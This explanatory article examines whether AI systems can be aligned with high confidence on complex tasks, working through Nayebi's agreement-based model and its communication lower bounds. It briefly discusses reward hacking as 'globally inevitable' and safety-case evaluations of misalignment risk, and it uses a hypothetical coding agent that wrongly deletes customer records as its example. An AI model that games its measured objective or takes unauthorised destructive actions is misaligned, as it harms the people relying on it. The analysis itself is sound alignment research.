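# Whether AI systems can be aligned with high confidence on complex tasks

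## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives that the people they serve want them to pursue. A system that does so on a task is aligned on that task. Most of the work is practical. Developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, test it, and correct the faults they find. This improves behaviour but does not establish how confident anyone can be about untested situations. High-confidence alignment is a stricter standard that requires showing that the probability of failure is below a small stated limit.

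In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (February 2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that ensuring high-confidence alignment on complex tasks "may be impractical, even under ideal conditions". Nayebi named "large state spaces, many subtasks, or distributional complexity" as sources of complexity. The paper treats alignment as a communication problem, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree, closely enough and with high enough probability, about the value of their objectives. Its theorems give the number of messages or the amount of computing needed to reach agreement, and these came out very high.

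Nayebi revised the paper for the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference, and the discussion section no longer contains the sentence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) draws two more specific conclusions. The first is that encoding "all human values" in an AI system is "inherently intractable", meaning that it would take more resources than could realistically be supplied. The second is that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured objective while doing badly on the intended one, is "globally inevitable" when the state space is large and the agents can only take a finite number of samples. Nayebi now expresses "cautious optimism" overall, arguing that alignment is feasible in principle if designers keep the list of objectives short and exploit the structure of the task. Nayebi's main candidate for a short list is corrigibility,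 an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

The two versions are compatible because the 2025 sentence is about complex tasks in general, with nothing assumed about their structure, while the 2026 conclusion is about what becomes possible once people choose their targets carefully. But someone who reads only the 2025 sentence will get a much bleaker view than the one Nayebi now defends.

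Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from the difficulty of checking a finished system. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that more capable systems could do more damage, so society will accept only a smaller probability of failure, but verifying so small an error becomes computationally intractable for highly expressive models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can give general guarantees across open-ended conditions of use, though narrow and well-specified objectives may be achievable. Nayebi's argument rests on the difficulty of conveying the objectives, so it would apply even if checking took no effort.

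### What "high confidence" can mean

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, and wants to be confident that the agent will not delete customer records without permission. The company might want at least four things.

The claim might require a low rate of bad behaviour, say one wrongful deletion in a million tasks. Whether that is low enough depends on how many tasks the system handles. At ten million tasks a day, an agent would wrongly delete records about ten times a day, and Großmann gives such repeated exposure as one reason near-perfect alignment may not suffice. A system with an excellent average score can also fail rarely but severely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for studying worst outcomes on this basis.

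An agent can have a low rate of wrongful deletions without there being strong evidence that the rate is low. If the agent has completed 200 tasks without a wrongful deletion, its true rate may be one in a million, but an agent with a rate of one in 300 would also complete 200 tasks without one about half the time. Developers present evidence of this sort in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method for working out how much confidence in the main claim remains given that doubt.

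METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the developer Anthropic's case for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, METR found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that the company has missed a severe and pervasive misalignment in its models. It supports this rating with four lines of argument that each reach only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason.

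A proof gives a different kind of confidence, because it removes doubt about the reasoning but not about the assumptions. If engineers proved that the coding agent would never issue a delete command, the agent could still overwrite every record with blanks. More generally, Großmann points out that when proposals combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model.

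The most demanding standard is a worst-case guarantee, which holds in every situation, including those arranged by an adversary. A proof may not provide this, because a theorem can be about an average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a bound on how often an AI system errs after training in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. It says that such a bound is enough only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to produce an unacceptable outcome. The bound is therefore not enough for a coding agent that can delete the only copy of a database, where one bad action could be unacceptable.

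Nayebi's standard combines these. The results are proofs that allow a small probability of failure, so they do not require good behaviour in every state. The worst case enters when Nayebi asks what resources alignment requires, because the answer has to cover every possible task, including those constructed to be as hard as possible.

### States, objectives and subtasks

Suppose the company asks its coding agent to fix a fault in the billing software. A state of this task is a complete description of everything that could matter to the objectives. We can build this description by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write to the live database, whether there is a recent backup, whether the tests cover the billing code, and whether any of the files contains a password. Each question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so forty questions allow 2⁴⁰,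 or about 10¹². D is the number of states the task can be in, and it can be this large even when the questions fit on one page.

The figure is an upper limit, since some answers rule out others (a project without tests cannot have a passing test). But forty features are very few. For present-day language models, Nayebi takes a state to be the prompt plus the record of the model's actions and tool use, and a few pages of text can vary in far more than forty ways. Rare hazards increase D further, because people who care about a hazard have to distinguish the states that contain it from those that do not.

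An objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The company might have four objectives for the billing task: the repair works, customer data stay private, the records survive, and the agent reports truthfully what it did. M is the number of objectives. In the formal model each objective belongs to its own task, so M is also the number of tasks. Nayebi's example for language models has five objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. N is the number of agents, including both people and AI systems. With a developer, a security officer and the coding agent, N = 3.

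Subtasks are the steps of the work: reading the fault report, finding the error, editing the code, running the tests, and installing the new version. They are easy to confuse with objectives, especially because the 2025 sentence refers to "many subtasks" while the theorems behind it count objectives. Privacy, for example, is a single objective that applies at all five steps. A step adds to M only if it brings a new objective. The model also has no rule for how the outcome of one task changes the next, so it does not represent how a wrong diagnosis at the start can spoil all the work that follows.

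### Three kinds of distributional complexity

A distribution assigns a probability to each state, and people may call one complex for reasons that have little to do with each other.

The probabilities may be hard to sample from. An agent with limited computing power cannot go through 10¹² states one by one, so it estimates by drawing examples, and after each message it has to draw them from its updated beliefs. This is easy in a case Nayebi describes, where the features are independent, like separate coin tosses. The agent fixes the features it has learned about and tosses a coin for each of the rest, which takes about forty steps for forty features, whatever the value of D. If the features depend on each other in complicated ways, there may be no such shortcut. The agent might have to draw from its original beliefs and discard every example that conflicts with what it now knows. When only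 one example in a billion fits, it needs about a billion draws to get a usable one. This sense is the closest to Nayebi's 2025 argument that bounded agents need exponential computation mainly because nothing is assumed about the structure of these beliefs.

The distribution may instead have a long tail of rare cases. If there are 10,000 different hazards in billing systems and each turns up once in a million tasks, the agent will meet one of them in about 1% of its tasks, and testers may never have seen that one. Such a distribution can still be easy to sample from. Forty weighted coin tosses can simulate forty independent features that are each present 1% of the time, but the probability that all forty are present is 10⁻⁸⁰, so no realistic number of samples will include that state. The long tail matters most in the AAAI version, where Nayebi argues that finite samples systematically miss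 rare states with high losses.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. The company might test its agent on small online shops and then sell it to a hospital. The tests didn't include hospital billing, although it is neither rare nor hard to simulate for someone who thinks of it. The debate proposal deals with shift by continuing to train the system during use, which is meant to keep the error rate steady. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concedes that this remedy fails when the stakes are high. Nayebi's theorems take the states of each task, and each agent's beliefs about them, as given at the start. They have no separate stages of testing and use, so they don't directly address shift.

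### Tolerance, failure probability and the union bound

An agent's prior is the probability it gives to each state before receiving any information. The developer may think a missing backup is very unlikely, while the coding agent, having processed thousands of badly kept projects, thinks it is common. The two can then have exactly the same objective and still disagree about how much damage to expect from the same command. If all the agents start with the same prior, they have a common prior. Nayebi allows the agents to have different priors, which is more realistic for people and machines.

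Messages bring the estimates closer. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is how far two estimates may differ and still count as agreeing. With ε = 0.05, the developer's estimate of 0.90 and the agent's estimate of 0.93 agree. The failure probability δ (delta) is the allowed chance that the agents' final estimates differ by more than ε.

With several objectives, small chances of failure add up. If agreement fails 1% of the time on each of 100 objectives, and the failures are independent, then at least one fails about 63% of the time. To keep the total under control Nayebi uses a standard inequality called the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Write Fⱼ for the event that agreement fails on objective j. If each Fⱼ has a probability of at most δ/M, then

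P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_M) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_M) ≤ M × (δ/M) = δ.

To keep the total failure rate for the four billing objectives within 1%, it is enough to hold each to 0.25%. The inequality needs no assumption about whether the failures are independent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If all four agreements always failed on the same occasions, each could fail 1% of the time and the total would still be 1%. The stricter limit on each objective also requires more work. In Nayebi's main method, part of the work grows with the square of 1/δ, so replacing δ with δ/M multiplies that part by M², in addition to the work added by having M objectives.

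### Bounds and rates of growth

An upper bound is an amount of resources that a particular method is proved not to exceed. A lower bound is an amount that no method in a stated class can go below. Only a lower bound can show that a problem is hard, since a method that uses a lot of resources may just be inefficient.

The 2025 claim is better supported for many objectives than for many states. In Nayebi's first version, the lower bound concerned the numbers of tasks and agents, while the part of the claim about large state spaces rested on upper bounds, which describe what Nayebi's own methods require. Nayebi left open whether better methods could handle large state spaces faster and whether a stronger lower bound existed. The AAAI version has lower bounds that include D, but they apply only to particular classes of method. The proved minimum for methods of every kind depends on M, N and ε,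 but not on D.

The lower bounds are also worst-case bounds, meaning that for some objectives and some priors, every method in the class requires a lot of resources. For comparison, any method that sorts lists by comparing pairs of items needs about n log n comparisons for some lists of n items, but confirming that a list is already in order takes only n − 1. Similarly, a task with helpful structure may require far less than the bound. Großmann, who relies on similar worst-case results, grants that they do not imply that every restricted case is hard.

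How fast the required work grows matters more than how much a small example needs. Linear growth means that doubling a quantity doubles the work, while exponential growth means that adding a fixed amount to the quantity multiplies the work. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, D, so work that is linear in D is exponential in the number of features. If agreement took one message per state and the agents exchanged a million messages a second, forty features would take about 13 days and sixty would take about 36,500 years. Some of the bounds for agents with limited computing power are exponential in D itself. With only forty states, far fewer than forty features produce, e^D already exceeds 200 quadrillion.

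### The ideal conditions

Nayebi's basic model assumes ideal conditions for cooperation. The agents are perfectly rational, meaning that they update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. They can compute without limit, so the model measures only how much they communicate. Their messages arrive without noise, and no agent tries to deceive another. Each agent knows which states the others can tell apart. The person has every reason to cooperate because, as Nayebi points out, the AI system is trying to align with an objective the person already holds.

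Real people reason imperfectly, real AI systems have limited computing power, and either may misreport what they believe. Nayebi therefore argues that if alignment is hard for the ideal agents, it can only be harder in practice. He supports this with theorems showing that limited computing power and noisy messages together steeply increase the proved bounds on the resources required. The argument is convincing for a fixed problem, because taking abilities away from the agents does not help them solve it.

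The argument's weak point is that real tasks may be much easier than the problem it analyzes. Its ideal agents have to be ready for any objectives and any priors, while real ones face particular tasks. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may start out with beliefs close to people's own, and Nayebi suggests that the difference could be small on average, or even negligible. But a small average difference would give little assurance about rare states, which matter most for high confidence. A system might also behave acceptably without agreeing with anyone about the value of every objective, for instance by asking permission before any step it cannot undo.

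### The argument as a list of premises

Put as strongly as the theorems allow, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system has high-confidence alignment on a task only if it and the people it serves agree, within ε, about the value of every objective, with a total failure probability of at most δ.
2. For some tasks, every method of reaching such agreement has a cost that grows at least in proportion to M, the number of objectives, and to the square of N, the number of agents. This holds even for ideal agents.
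3. For some tasks and some broad classes of method, the cost also grows at least in proportion to D, the number of states. For a class of methods that rely on sampling, it can grow exponentially with D.
4. The complex tasks that people want AI systems to do have a very large M or D, and they resemble the tasks in premises 2 and 3 closely enough to share their costs.
5. Real people and AI systems cannot reach agreement more cheaply than ideal agents can.
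6. Nobody can afford costs of that size.

Therefore high-confidence alignment on complex tasks is impractical, even under ideal conditions.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical, so anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept them if the proofs are correct. The other premises are claims about the world, which no theorem can settle. The argument depends most on premise 4, and Nayebi's "cautious optimism" amounts to the hope that designers can make that premise false by choosing fewer objectives and more structured tasks.

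## Agreement between agents as a model of alignment

Nayebi's argument starts from the premise that an aligned AI system agrees with the people it serves about the value of their objectives. The mathematics comes from game theory, where researchers have asked since the 1970s whether two rational people with different information can keep disagreeing once they talk to each other. They found that if the two start with the same prior, they must end up agreeing, and can do so quickly. Nayebi finds that agreement takes much longer when the agents have different priors, or when there are many objectives and agents.

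### Why rational people cannot agree to disagree

Aumann proved the founding theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people start with the same prior, receive different information, and each update their probability for some event. If these new probabilities, called posteriors, are common knowledge, they must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, two people who watch something happen in plain sight of each other have common knowledge of it.

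Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, because three heads and one tail also give 2/3. They may then have to exchange revised numbers several times, but the exchange cannot end in disagreement.

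The proof considers the smallest set of states that both people commonly know to contain the true one. This set is made up of whole groups of states that the first person cannot tell apart. If the first person's posterior is q in every group, then the probability of the event over the whole set is also q. The set is also made up of whole groups for the second person, so by the same reasoning this probability equals the second person's posterior. Both people have the same prior, so their posteriors must be equal.

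The last step fails if the priors differ. Aumann took the assumption of equal priors from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four other assumptions that the proof needs but that Aumann did not state in the theorem.

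### Four states and four announcements

Aumann's theorem applies once people's posteriors are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that people with a common prior can reach that point by repeatedly announcing their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. This process always ends in agreement after a finite number of steps.

Suppose Alice is a person and Rob is an AI system (the names are Nayebi's). Their task has four equally likely states. The objective f is 1 in states 1 and 4, and 0 in states 2 and 3. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Rob can tell only whether the state is 4, so its knowledge partition is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Each also knows the other's partition. The true state is 1.

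| Announcement | What it rules out | States Alice still considers possible | States Rob still considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first) | | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | nothing | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Rob: 1/3 | state 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | state 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Rob: 1/2 | nothing more | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Alice's first announcement reveals nothing, because she would also have said 1/2 if the state had been 3 or 4. Rob then announces 1/3, since f is 1 in one of the three states it considers possible. Rob would have announced 1 in state 4, so that state is now publicly ruled out. Alice had already excluded it, so her estimate stays at 1/2.

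Alice announces 1/2 again, and because she has heard Rob's 1/3, Rob can infer that the state is not 3. If it were, Alice would have started with {3, 4}, Rob's 1/3 would have ruled out state 4, and she would now announce 0. Rob is left with states 1 and 2, and its estimate rises to 1/2.

Aumann used this example, with the states numbered differently, to show why common knowledge matters. Before anyone spoke, Alice already knew that Rob's estimate was 1/3, and Rob knew that Alice's was 1/2 because hers is 1/2 in every state. They could still disagree because Rob thought the state might be 3, and in that state Alice would not know whether Rob's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

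### Agreement in a limited number of messages

Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This refuted the conjecture he began with, that honest, rational people disagree because the conversation needed to reach agreement, though finite, could be too long to carry out.

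The limit is 64 messages when ε and δ are both 1/4, and 40,000 when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for four states as for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Aaronson's proof tracks the square of each agent's estimate, averaged over all the states according to the prior. This average can never exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1. When Alice announces her estimate, Rob combines it with what it already knew. Across all the states in which she would have made the same announcement, Rob's new estimates average out to hers. It follows that

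average of Rob's squared estimate − average of Alice's squared estimate = average of (Rob's estimate − Alice's estimate)².

Until the agents agree, their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, so the right-hand side is more than δε². Each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so the agents can send at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

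In the four-state example, the average squared estimate rises as Alice and Rob exchange estimates. Alice's estimate starts at 1/2 in every state, so her average square is 1/4. Rob's estimate is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, so his average square is 1/3. After Rob announces his estimate, Alice's estimates in the four states become 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1, and her average square rises to 3/8. Her next announcement brings Rob to the same four estimates, so the average stays at 3/8 and they agree in every state.

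The agents do not need to announce exact estimates, which could take unlimited digits. Aaronson showed that they can instead send "high", "medium" or "low", measured against the estimate of an imaginary listener who has heard only the conversation. The limit then has the same form, though the constant in Aaronson's proof makes it about 3,000 times larger. Announcing estimates is not always the best method, since Aaronson constructed cases in which it takes almost 1/ε² messages and a different method takes two.

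### The full definition

Nayebi extends this conversation to M tasks and N agents, with at least one person and one AI system among them, and does not require a common prior. The resulting condition is ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement, which has these parts:

- Each task j has a finite set of states, Sⱼ, with Dⱼ members.
- Each task has an objective, fⱼ, which gives every state a number from 0 to 1. Scores on any other scale can be converted to this one.
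- Each agent i has its own prior over the states of each task. When each agent has a single prior, the prior distance νⱼ between two agents is the sum, over all states, of the differences between their probabilities. Priors of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) over two states are 0.2 apart.
- Each agent has a knowledge partition for each task. After t rounds, it determines which states the agent still considers possible, given the true state.
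- A message is a number that depends only on the states the sender considers possible. It can simply be the sender's current estimate. Every receiver discards the states in which the sender would have sent a different message, so the partitions become finer as the conversation goes on.

Write Eⁱⱼ for agent i's expected value of fⱼ after the last round, calculated from the agent's own prior and the states it still considers possible. The agents have reached agreement if, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

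Pr( |Eⁱⱼ − Eᵏⱼ| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ.

Aumann's theorem covers the special case with one task, a common prior, and ε and δ both zero. Aaronson's result allows positive ε and δ but still requires a common prior.

In the four-state example, the initial estimates differ by 1/6 in states 1, 2 and 3 and by 1/2 in state 4. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, Alice and Rob meet the criterion before either has spoken, because their estimates are close enough with probability 3/4. With ε = 0.1 and the same δ, they meet it only after the third announcement.

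Each task j has its own εⱼ and δⱼ because some mistakes matter more than others. Nayebi compares making a sandwich, welding aircraft parts and running a nuclear power plant, and leaves the thresholds to public policy. With N agents, where N is more than two, each pair may fail with probability at most δⱼ/N². There are fewer than N² pairs, so by the union bound the chance that at least one pair fails stays below δⱼ.

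The definition also assumes that every agent knows the others' initial partitions. Aaronson explains that without this assumption, messages would be useless, because a receiver could not tell which states to discard. The usual justification is that a complete description of a state includes what each agent knows in that state. This is a strong assumption for a developer and a language model, because the developer would have to know what the model would have noticed in every possible version of the project.

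### Fitting existing methods into the model

In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi identified four features that earlier theories of alignment share: repeated reasoning, mutual updating, common knowledge, and convergence within a shared framework. Nayebi argues that methods with these features are all forms of agreement, so they need at least the resources that any form of agreement needs. The argument fits some methods better than others.

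Training on human feedback is the most familiar case. Nayebi treats the human raters and the AI systems as the agents, and the comparisons, ratings and safety flags as the messages. Agreement corresponds to a consistent reward model, the part of the system that predicts the raters' scores. The framework's states and objectives fit this case easily, but its conversation between agents fits less well because nearly all the information flows from the raters to the model. A rater who marks an answer as harmful usually does not learn the model's estimate and then revise the mark.

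Nayebi represents the two AI systems in a debate as agents that must agree exactly, so ε and δ are both zero. The agreement criterion replaces the judge, who is not an agent in this version. If the answer has several binary digits, each digit can be a separate objective. This model leaves out the rivalry between the debaters, which is meant to stop them from settling on a convenient falsehood.

The third method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a person and a robot both receive the reward that the person cares about, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. Nayebi combines the state of the world and both agents' actions into a single state, uses the reward as the objective, and treats the agents' expectations of the reward as the messages. CIRL has an implicit common prior because both agents start from the same distribution over initial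 states. The difficulty is that the robot in CIRL has to learn the reward, whereas Nayebi's agents can already calculate the value of any state.

### Agreement on something false

Nayebi's pessimistic conclusion follows only if agreement is necessary for alignment. If agreement is not also sufficient, agents could do everything required to agree and still not be aligned.

Even the four-state example contains a mild failure. Alice and Rob settle on 1/2 in both state 1, where the true value of f is 1, and state 2, where it is 0. Their answer is wrong in both states, although the errors cancel out on average if their common prior is correct.

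Agents can also agree without combining what they know. Suppose Alice knows which of two servers is live, and Rob knows which of the two a command will erase. The command is safe only if these are different servers. If all four combinations are equally likely, each thinks the command has a 1/2 chance of being safe. They agree exactly, and they would learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, however many times they did so. If Alice named the live server, Rob would know whether the command was safe. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether agents agree from whether they reach the belief they would have held after sharing all their information.

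A shared mistake is worse, because the agents can't discover it by exchanging estimates. If Alice and Rob are both confident that the backup runs every night, they can agree that a risky command is acceptable even though the backup stopped in March. Aaronson calculates the probability of agreement under the agents' own prior, and grants that it is hard to prove anything if that prior does not match reality. Both agents might consider the true state extremely unlikely. Nayebi's method brings the agents to a common prior and then relies on Aaronson's result, so its δ has the same limitation. A δ of one in a million means that the chance of disagreement is one in a million under the agents' prior, but the actual chance of harm may be much higher.

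Agents can agree with little communication partly because they do not have to find the objective's true value. Aaronson points out that if the objective is a random function of two pieces of information, each n bits long, the agents must exchange on the order of n bits to approximate its true value within 1/10. They need far fewer bits to agree with each other.

Nayebi replies that safety should be defined relative to a human perspective. There is no accepted definition of safety that applies everywhere, and there may never be one. Nayebi compares the approach to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which checks whether people can tell a machine's behaviour from a human's and does not define intelligence itself. Under this approach, an AI system is safe if it shares the objectives people set for it.

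The reply works well for values. If Alice cares more about privacy than speed, there is no outside standard of correct preferences that the system should follow instead. The reply does not help with facts, because whether a backup exists does not depend on anyone's perspective, and Alice herself would reject the agreed estimate if she knew the truth. So agreement is not sufficient for alignment. This makes a guarantee of agreement less valuable, but it does not weaken the pessimistic argument. If agreement is necessary and already takes too many resources, having to get the facts right as well can only increase the resources required.

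### Beliefs about states and the learning of values

In Nayebi's model, the AI system largely knows what people want, whereas much of the worry about alignment is that it might not. Rob cannot calculate an expected value of f without knowing what f is in each state. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi explicitly requires that every agent, human or AI, be able to evaluate the objective in any state. Rob and Alice disagree about which state they are in, but if someone described a particular deletion to Rob in full, Rob could give it the same score as Alice.

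Nayebi defends the requirement by pointing out that nobody has to write the objective down. People often struggle to specify what they want but can recognise it when they see it, and the model requires only this recognition. This is a reasonable description of the person but assumes a great deal about the AI system, which would need to recognise what people want in every state, including states unlike anything in its training. A system that could do this would already have solved much of the problem that human feedback is meant to solve.

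The model can represent uncertainty about values if each state also includes facts about what the person wants. Rob might know how good a deletion would be if Alice values speed, and how good if she values caution, without knowing which she values. Nayebi similarly suggests treating preferences as hidden variables that the agents infer from behaviour and communication. The theorems still hold, but the number of states, D, grows. Ten yes-or-no questions about Alice's preferences can multiply it by 1,024.

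Nayebi's proof that agents can reach agreement assumes that they can evaluate the objective, so it does not show that a system can learn human values from scratch. The lower bounds show that agreement can require a lot of communication even between agents who know exactly how to score every state.

### The Bayesian best case

Real people do not talk like ideal Bayesian agents. In Aaronson's example, two people discuss whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to raise Bob's estimate to 90% on average. Few people expect this when they argue.

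Nayebi accepts this and uses the ideal agents as a benchmark. In the 2026 talk, Nayebi drew from it the "operating principle" that designers should avoid in practice what is already inefficient in the ideal setting. Nayebi also answers the more practical objection that people disagree about most things and civilisation has survived. The reply is that many tasks do not need close agreement, and that people should hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other because they are creating it deliberately.

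An easier goal than full agreement might be enough, so the benchmark does not show that full agreement is the right goal. Suppose Alice values restoring a file from backup at 0.9 and Rob values it at 0.6, while both value overwriting the file at 0.2. Their estimates for restoring the file differ by 0.3, far more than a tolerance of 0.05, yet both would choose to restore it. Nayebi grants that agents do not always need to agree on full expectations. The model can instead use an objective that equals 1 if a given action is the best one and 0 otherwise. The agents then need to agree only about which action is best, though each still has to reach that view from its own prior.

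### Deferring to the person

An AI system might not need a view of its own. In the four-state example, Alice could announce her estimate in one message, and Rob could act on it. Rob would still believe that the value is 1/3, so by Nayebi's criterion the two would not have agreed within a tolerance of 0.1. But if alignment means acting on the objectives of the people a system serves, Rob may be aligned anyway.

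Deference can require little communication on tasks where agreement requires a lot. Four binary digits are enough to convey any estimate to within 0.05, so Alice could send her estimates for the four objectives of the billing task in 16 digits, however many states the task has. The number of digits still grows with the number of objectives, since she has to send an estimate for each one. Deference is therefore a much stronger objection to the part of the pessimistic argument that depends on large state spaces than to the part that depends on many objectives.

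Rob could also adopt Alice's prior instead of her estimates. Nayebi's agents with limited computing power can already sample from each other's priors, so this would not require a new ability. A Bayesian has no reason to exchange its prior for someone else's, but engineers could design a system to do so. Nayebi notes that with a common prior, the upper bound on computation no longer includes the part that depends on D. The rest can still be enormous.

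If Rob defers to Alice's estimates, his own knowledge goes unused. If the true state were 4, Rob would know for certain that f is 1 but would still act on Alice's estimate of 1/2. The company presumably uses a coding agent because it notices things that its developers miss. Alice would also have to supply estimates for each new situation, which she could not do for ten million tasks a day. If Rob predicted her answers instead of asking, the predictions would have to be accurate in the rare cases where a mistake does the most damage.

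Deference is therefore most useful for a small number of decisions that a person can judge well, such as whether to allow a deletion. For those decisions, a system can be aligned without agreeing with the person in Nayebi's sense. But for a long task that no developer can follow in detail, Alice's estimate may be little better than a guess, and a system that defers to it will carry out her mistakes.

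## The cost of many separate objectives

Even if an AI system simply defers to Alice, she has to tell it something about each thing she cares about. Nayebi's most general theorem, Proposition 1, turns this into a minimum cost. It applies even to ideal agents, whatever method they use, including methods that involve random choices. Nayebi states that for some objectives and some priors, N agents cannot agree on M objectives without exchanging a number of bits of at least the order of

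M × N² × log(1/ε).

"Of the order of" here means some fixed fraction of this quantity. Nayebi counts bits so that the result covers messages of any length. Nayebi calls the result a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes from it that nobody can encode all human values in an AI system. The proof supports the growth with M, but not the growth with N².

### How the proof works

In Nayebi's proof, each agent receives a private whole number for each task, drawn at random from 2ⁿ consecutive values. The objective is the sum of the agents' numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. With two agents, this is the average of two private scores between 0 and 1. For example, Alice might know how badly customers need a repair and Rob might know how safe it is, and the repair's value might be the average of those two scores. Scores on later tasks are higher by a known amount, which doesn't make those tasks harder. All the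 agents have the same prior, in which every value is equally likely, so none of the difficulty comes from differences in their starting beliefs.

Suppose Rob sends Alice t bits, which allows 2ᵗ different messages. After any one of these, Alice has a single estimate, and it matches Rob's only if Rob's number falls within a narrow band. Raising Rob's number by one raises the objective by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so a band of width ε contains ε × 2ⁿ⁺¹ values. That is a fraction 2ε of the 2ⁿ values Rob might have. All the messages together can cover at most 2ᵗ such bands. Since the two must agree with probability at least 1 − δ,

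2ᵗ × 2ε ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore t ≥ log₂((1 − δ)/2ε).

When ε and δ are both 0.01, t is about 5.6 bits. This count has a small error. Alice's estimate can be too high or too low, so the band should be twice as wide, which lowers t to about 4.6 bits. But Rob also has to learn about Alice's number, and the same reasoning applies to her messages, so the two still need more than 5.6 bits in total.

Nayebi then multiplies this number of bits by the number of tasks, M, and by the number of pairs of agents, N(N − 1)/2. Multiplying by M is justified because the numbers for different tasks are independent, so learning one gives no information about another. Combining tasks in one message doesn't change this. If Alice and Rob have to agree on all M objectives, each message covers at most a fraction (2ε)ᴹ of the possible combinations. The minimum for M objectives is therefore M × log₂(1/2ε) + log₂(1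 − δ) bits, where δ is now the chance of failing on any of them. The second term does not depend on M, so each additional objective adds log₂(1/2ε) bits.

### From five objectives to one for every state

At 5.6 bits each, a million independent objectives need about 0.7 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Supplying the information would be harder for people than storing it on a computer. The table shows how much data different numbers of objectives require, and how long one person would take to supply it by answering one question per objective, at a rate of one every ten seconds without a break.

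| Independent objectives | Minimum data | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 bits | 50 seconds |
| 1 million | 0.7 megabytes | 116 days |
| 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) | 0.8 terabytes | 350,000 years |
| 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) | 0.8 exabytes | 365 billion years |

A large company could collect answers about a million objectives by dividing the questions among its staff, if they all wanted the same things. The work becomes impractical only when the number of objectives, M, is itself exponential in something else. Nayebi gives the example of M growing in proportion to D, the number of possible states of the world, which would happen if every state needed its own objective. Forty yes-or-no features would then produce up to 2⁴⁰ objectives.

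The required confidence has almost no effect on this minimum. Reducing δ from one half to one in a billion raises it from 4.6 bits to 5.6 for a single objective. Dividing the tolerance ε by ten adds only 3.3 bits per objective. So Proposition 1 does not explain why high-confidence alignment should be harder than ordinary alignment. If a task has too many independent objectives to communicate, agreeing on all of them half the time is about as impractical as agreeing on them almost always.

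### Why the number of pairs does not set the cost

A simple calculation shows that one bit can serve many pairs at once, but Nayebi gets the factor N² by adding up the bits needed for every pair as though each bit could serve only one.

Suppose 100 agents each have a number, and one of them acts as a hub. The other 99 round their numbers to one of 2,500 levels and send them to the hub, which adds everything up and sends the total back to each of them. A rounded number takes about 11.3 bits and the total about 17.9, so the exchange takes 99 × 29.2 bits, or about 2,900. Rounding changes each agent's contribution by at most 0.0001, so the total is within 0.01 of the true value. If an agent corrects the total for its own rounding, its estimate moves by at most 0.0001, so all the agents still agree well within the tolerance.

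The pairwise count gives 4,950 pairs × 5.6 bits, or roughly 28,000 bits, for the same task. This cannot be a minimum if a simple method needs only about a tenth as much. The gap widens with more agents, because doubling N roughly doubles what the hub handles but quadruples the number of pairs. If the agents only have to agree with each other and the total can be inaccurate, 64 levels are enough and the exchange takes about 1,900 bits.

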